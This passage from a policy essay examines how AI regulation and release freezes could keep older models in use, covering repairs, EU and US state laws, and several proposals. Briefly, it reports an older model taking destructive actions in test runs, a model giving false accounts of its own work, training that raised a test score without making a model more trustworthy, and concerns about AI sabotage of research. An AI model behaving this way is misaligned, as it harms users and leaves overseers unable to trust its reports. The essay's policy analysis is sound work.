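If customers did leave, they would no longer be locked in, but they might not be safer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. According to The Decoder, when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from developing ways to exploit software flaws. Kimi K3 was the best open model at these tasks, though well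 behind the leading American models.

These findings are mostly about misuse, and criminals can already download Kimi K3. A freeze would move ordinary customers, such as hospitals and software firms, to open models. For these customers, misuse matters less than how often a model makes mistakes or ignores instructions, and there is much less evidence on that.

### Repairing a model that stays in use

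A developer can make a hosted model safer without replacing it, by adding filters around it or training it further. Adding filters is quicker. In June, Anthropic added a new one to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and it could put similar filters around older models. A repair to a hosted model also reaches every user at once, whereas the owners of old reactors had to modify each plant separately.

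Normally, developers have little reason to keep repairing old models. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Deprecations* both call a model "legacy" when it no longer receives updates. During a freeze, a company's newest model on sale would still be its main product, so the company would have a much stronger reason to maintain it.

Further training can create a problem for customers who need a model to stay the same. OpenAI sells dated versions of its models, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, so that a business can test a version and know that it won't change. If OpenAI retrained that version to fix a fault, its answers to unrelated questions might change too, and the business would have to repeat its tests. Filters avoid much of this problem because they don't change the model, but they can't make it better at arithmetic or more honest about its work.

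In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether extra training could improve the behaviour of older Claude models, measured by how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. One method trained the models to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, without including dilemmas the models faced themselves. This cut their misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing a temptation yourself.

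Two other kinds of training material helped: stories about AIs that behave well, and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

The more obvious method, training a model directly on cases like those in the test, worked less well. It improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. The model had apparently learned to handle one kind of situation without becoming more trustworthy in others.

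That failure matters because training on similar cases is probably the first repair a developer would try after an accident. Suppose an old model had corrupted dosing records, and its developer trained it on thousands of similar records until it stopped making the error. A regulator who repeated the original test would see a perfect score, but the model might still invent laboratory results. To find out, the regulator would need tests that the developer hadn't used in training.

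Kutasov and colleagues' work is good evidence that a developer can improve an old model's behaviour without building a new generation. But it is an experiment, and a model that almost never misbehaves on one fictional test may still misbehave more often in a hospital. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more general warning in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

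The two findings are compatible. Some training carries over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on this, so they have to check each repair. Training in ethics also addresses bad behaviour rather than lack of skill, so it won't help if an old model misreads a prescription because it isn't capable enough.

### Do old models pass the third test?

How long an old hosted model stays in use depends almost entirely on whether a freeze is in force. Without one, developers withdraw old models so quickly that few people could use one for long. A freeze would probably keep old models in use until it ended or open models became clearly better. A one-year freeze could double the working life of a model like Opus 4.1, from 12 months to 24, but would add less than 2% to the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years.

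Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model in December 2025, and in one test it took destructive actions in a quarter of runs. Anthropic has since released five newer Opus models and will shut Opus 4.5 down on 22 January 2027. If the government had frozen all releases in December 2025 and kept the freeze in place, Opus 4.5 would still be Anthropic's newest model. Its developers would have had a year to repair it, but nobody knows how close they could have brought it to its successors.

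People also keep using old open models, but mostly not because of any restriction. Someone still running Llama 3.1 in 2026 could have switched to many newer models, so a freeze would not be why they kept it. A freeze would add to the harm from old open models mainly if it also stopped developers from publishing better ones.

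## How AI laws and proposals treat models already released

If a freeze comes, legislators will probably draft it in a hurry, starting from existing laws. The European Union's AI Act exempts many older AI systems. California, New York and Illinois treat old and new models almost alike, mainly because none of them requires permission to release a model. Most of the stricter proposals would give officials more power over new models than over old ones.

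### What the EU exempts

The AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Systems that employers use to screen job applicants, for example, count as high-risk, as do those that are safety components of medical devices. The table shows how Article 111 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, treats products that were on the market before the rules for them began.

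| Product | On the market before | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Most high-risk systems | The day the high-risk rules start to apply | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The day the high-risk rules start to apply | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-made by 2 December 2026 |
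| Parts of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The Act's outright bans, for instance on certain kinds of social scoring, apply to old and new systems alike.

Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the businesses that build on them. Developers of the riskiest models must also test them and protect them against cyberattacks (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for older models.

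Few hosted models will last until the compliance deadline. If OpenAI keeps to its announced shutdown dates, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will never have to comply. The deadline matters more for old open models such as Llama 3.1, but their developers can't repair copies that other people hold.

The exemption for most high-risk systems has no end date. If a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants the day before the rules begin, the tool can stay in use indefinitely without the risk management, record-keeping and human oversight required of a tool launched a day later. This meets the first test for harmful lock-in.

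The 2026 amendment made the exemption larger. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives August 2026 as the original date for many of the high-risk rules. The amending law, which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, changed the timetable and replaced the exemption's fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 with whatever date the rules start to apply. Each month of postponement therefore exempts another month's products and gives companies more time to launch a product early to avoid the rules.

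### When a repair ends the exemption

An exempt high-risk system loses its exemption if its maker changes the design significantly. According to the Act's preamble, a significant design change is much the same as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the rules, or a change in its purpose. The maker of a new system can describe future changes in its first assessment and make them later without a new one, much as makers of medical AI can with an update plan. An exempt system has never had a first assessment, so its maker has no approved plan.

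A thorough repair could therefore trigger the full set of duties, as new turbine blades nearly did for Detroit Edison, but adding a filter probably wouldn't. The rule encourages companies to make small repairs and put off large ones, although nobody can measure the effect until the high-risk rules apply.

Many exempt systems may not stay exempt for long. A screening tool built on a hosted model, for example, has to switch models every year or two because developers retire old ones. If regulators treat the switch as a significant change, the tool will lose its exemption. If they don't, it could stay exempt while running on a different model.

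For general-purpose models, the problem is smaller. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (July 2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons pointed out that nobody knew whether a company that modified an exempt model would inherit the exemption. The firm thought it "farcical" that adjusting a few parameters might bring duties that didn't yet apply to the whole original model. The company making the adjustment might be unable to comply, since it would have no documents describing the original. The firm wanted every modified version to inherit the exemption, and warned that the rules would otherwise discourage companies from adapting models.

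Later that month, the European Commission issued less generous guidelines. As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For DeepSeek-R1, the threshold would be about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Retraining a model to fix a fault normally takes far less computing power, so the threshold should discourage few safety repairs.

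The guidelines also treat a developer's own later work on a model as part of the same model. This protects repairs, but a developer could try to pass off a much more capable model as an old one because both came from the same initial training. The EU's code of practice requires developers to reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the company decides what counts as significant.

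### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Models released before 2026 don't need a report unless the developer substantially modifies them. The law gives older models little other advantage, because large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, whether the frontier model involved is old or new.

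SB 53 should do little to discourage developers from repairing models, because writing a report costs little compared with retraining. The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that it doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between summaries.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In effect, this exempts many older models, because developers used less computing power in the past. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with 1/25 of that amount. But the threshold also exempts small new models, so it doesn't stop them from replacing old ones.

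New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows California's law. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to register, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also applies from January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors checking how a company follows its safety framework can look at old models as well as new ones, so Illinois's law comes closest to imposing a continuing duty on models already in use.

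*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls required transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules also hold back new models very little, so they cause almost no lock-in of older ones, but publishing a risk doesn't remove it.

After an accident, legislators could turn California's law into a freeze with one small change, replacing the duty to publish a report with a duty to get approval. The existing wording would then require approval for new and substantially modified models but not for unmodified old ones. This would favour old models and discourage large repairs to them.

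Kwon and Casper report that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would penalize developers only when they released a system outside the company. A developer that failed to get a new model through the bill's evaluation process could keep using it internally while its customers stayed on the old one.

### Exempting open models that already exist

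In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was working on a plan to license powerful models. It intended to exempt existing open models. It wanted to stop open models from becoming more capable, and accepted that nobody could withdraw those already released. The group also planned a quick exemption for models that were clearly not dangerous, and was moving towards a system in which less capable models would only need to be reported.

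The group was right that a recall would fail, but the exemption is broader than necessary. Without searching anyone's computer, a government could still regulate the cloud companies that run an old open model for paying customers. It could require them to use filters or to stop offering the model to hospitals.

Exempting old open models would also do less harm than exempting old hosted ones. People can strip the safeguards from any open model, so a new one is rarely much harder to misuse than an old one. Users who kept an old model would mainly miss out on better accuracy and behaviour in ordinary work.

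### A theoretical model in which weak rules make AI less safe

Exempting a general-purpose model while regulating the companies that use it can have a surprising effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with game theory at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. A developer first builds a general model and brings it to safety level $\beta_0$. A specialist, such as a company that makes hospital software, then raises the safety of the finished product to $\beta_1$. In the simplest version, their profits are

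$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r \beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $U_G$ is the developer's profit, $U_D$ is the specialist's, $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, $\delta$ is the developer's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ determine how quickly the cost of safety rises.

The table shows the most profitable choices under three sets of rules when $r = 4$, the two companies split revenue equally, and both costs equal 1.

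| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.6 for the specialist's product | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.6 for the specialist's product | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.76 | 3.24 |

In this example, the developer and the specialist each add one unit of safety when there are no rules. If a weak rule sets a minimum of 1.6 units for the specialist alone, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 1.6 by itself or leave the market. The specialist does only the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect.

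Rules work better when they bind both companies. Each company normally spends too little on safety because it pays the whole cost but gets only half the revenue. Requiring both to spend more can make the product safer and both companies richer.

Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as, without them, the developer would have spent something on safety and the specialist would have made a profit. They also tested versions in which companies choose between safety and performance. In one example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of their products less safe.

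This result is theoretical, and it treats safety as a single quantity that two companies add to in turn. In practice, a hospital software firm can't easily make up for a general-purpose model that invents facts. The developer also has other customers and a reputation to protect, so it would be unlikely to stop spending on safety. But the mechanism is plausible. If a law exempted old general-purpose models but made hospitals responsible for using them safely, the developer would have less reason to fix the models.

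The AI Act's original timetable might have favoured older models for a year. From August 2026, the makers of new high-risk systems would have had to meet the rules, while the developers of older models inside those systems had until August 2027. Postponing the high-risk rules shortens or removes that gap.

Regulating the developer alone also has a drawback. Williams and colleagues expect rules for developers to be necessary, but warn that developers might respond by restricting what other companies can change. That could stop an outside company from repairing a model its developer has lost interest in.

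### Ways to write rules that don't protect old models

An AI regulator could follow Huber's advice and approve any model at least as safe as the one customers would otherwise keep. The main objection is that an old model provides no comparison for abilities only the new one has, which may be the most dangerous. A low standard can also persist. Mythos 5 had an 80% rate in the hacking exercise, so a regulator that compared the next model with it on that test alone would have approved almost anything. If regulators accepted a 5% increase in failures with each generation because it seemed too small to matter, failures would be 28% higher after five generations.

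A faster route for safety updates would help old models more directly. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests one for a rule that would make developers wait before using a new model internally. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version early, such as a patched model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. But developers would be tempted to describe ordinary upgrades as safety updates. Officials would need to check that an update did not also make the model much more capable, and a quick check might miss new faults.

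Legislators could instead put the same continuing duties on all models in use. Developers would then gain nothing by keeping an old model, and would have to repair or withdraw it. This works well when a better model is on sale. But during a freeze, a developer that found repairs too expensive might withdraw a model that hospitals had no good way to replace.

A retirement date has a similar problem. An exemption that ended after 12 months would stop an old model from staying in use for years, but the date might arrive while the government was still blocking every replacement. Legislators would then probably extend the exemption. A better rule might require the developer to retire the old model six months after the regulator approved a replacement.

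Emergency orders could also expire automatically, say after 60 days, unless officials published reasons for renewing them. This would make it harder for a hasty freeze to last. However, a dangerous model doesn't become safe after 60 days, and a company might wait for the order to end instead of fixing the problem. Expiry also wouldn't help against delays like Europe's halt on GM crops, when officials stopped deciding applications. A deadline for decisions would help. But if approval became automatic when the deadline passed, as under the American drug law of 1938, an overworked official could let a harmful model through by doing nothing.

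### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers, identified, for instance, by their annual spending on research or computing. Regulators would examine everything the company does, including how it protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff, so an old model's release date wouldn't exempt it from scrutiny.

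They mainly argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. OpenAI then showed with o1 and the smaller o1-mini, versions of which were available from September 2024, that a model could do much better if it spent longer working on each answer. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, but almost certainly used too little computing power in training for the bill to cover it.

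A law that exempts models released before a certain date would miss later increases in their capabilities. A company can make an old model more capable without retraining it, by giving it more computing time for each answer or connecting it to better software.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed experiments or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If an AI system covered by the law discovers a better design, it is unclear whether the law should also cover a small model built with that design. States might answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep each model just below the threshold.

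The main objection to company-based rules is that a small company can still release a dangerous model, for example by finding a cheaper training method or modifying a powerful open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for particular models and uses still have a role.

Regulating companies rather than models also doesn't settle what the companies must do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open. If every large developer needed permission for each new model but none for its old ones, the law would cause the same lock-in as a rule for models. To avoid that, the law's duties have to cover models the companies already sell.

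Liability law could also cover models already released. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process, and that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. These rules make companies responsible for harm caused by defective software or by failing to provide a safety update. But they apply only to products put on the market after that date. Older AI systems stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't clearly cover software, so they face weaker liability rules even in Europe.

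### Amodei's plan for new legislation

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
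- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would also limit how quickly AI abilities advanced across the industry.

Some of these would help with old models. Evaluators inside a company could notice that an old model was causing problems, and the company would have to disclose serious incidents. But the power to block applies to new training, new internal uses and new releases, and none of the five principles covers withdrawing a model already on sale. If regulators used the power often, the plan would meet the first test. Amodei wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", which might have prevented an order as sudden as the one in June. An expiry date and a matching power over old models would further reduce the danger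 of lock-in.

The limit on advancing abilities could cause more lock-in than the power to block. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the limit would block models whose safety and security had not improved enough to match their greater capability. A new model that made half as many errors in hospital records as the old one might still be blocked because it was four times as good at hacking. Blocking it may be the right decision if the danger from hacking is large, but hospitals would keep using the old model, which makes twice as many errors.

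The waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, by contrast, would do little to keep customers on older models. It limits only how a developer uses a new model in its own research, so the developer could sell the model during the wait if it passed the tests. Meanwhile, its researchers would keep using the older model to help build the next AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because the older model is only slightly worse than the new one.

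*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a much stricter rule, quoted by annawang: for AI research, companies should use only AIs trained at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, that would mean models trained by about March. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, gave false accounts of its own work about three times as often as Mythos 5.1. Researchers would therefore have an assistant that was more likely to mislead them but less able to carry out sophisticated sabotage. The reduced ability to sabotage probably matters more, since the rule is meant to prevent a loss of control.

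Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to prevent misuse. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Customers have to stay on older models in the meantime, but if those employees are right, the new models fail the second test and the delay protects people.

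### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Stavins observed that established companies have often supported strict rules for newcomers for this reason. If the rules kept out a small company with a safer medical model, hospitals would keep using an older and less suitable one.

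However, Parekh says the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out most makers of small custom models. The waiting period would also slow the leading laboratories most, since they have the strongest models to use in their own research. Anthropic has already accepted some disadvantage by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. That makes the accusation less convincing, though a company can benefit from a rule it believes in.

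Which models a federal law would cover depends on how Congress defines the frontier. In October, Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would cover models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This seems a fair criticism of any fixed compute threshold, because computing gets cheaper every year. A revenue threshold would avoid that problem, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the $500 million thresholds in state laws spare them the extra work.

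Exempting all small models would be risky too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter, which may have few safeguards left. Legislators might address both concerns by reserving the expensive duties, such as resident evaluators, for the largest companies and requiring any company that sells a model for hospital use to show that it makes serious errors no more often than the model it would replace.
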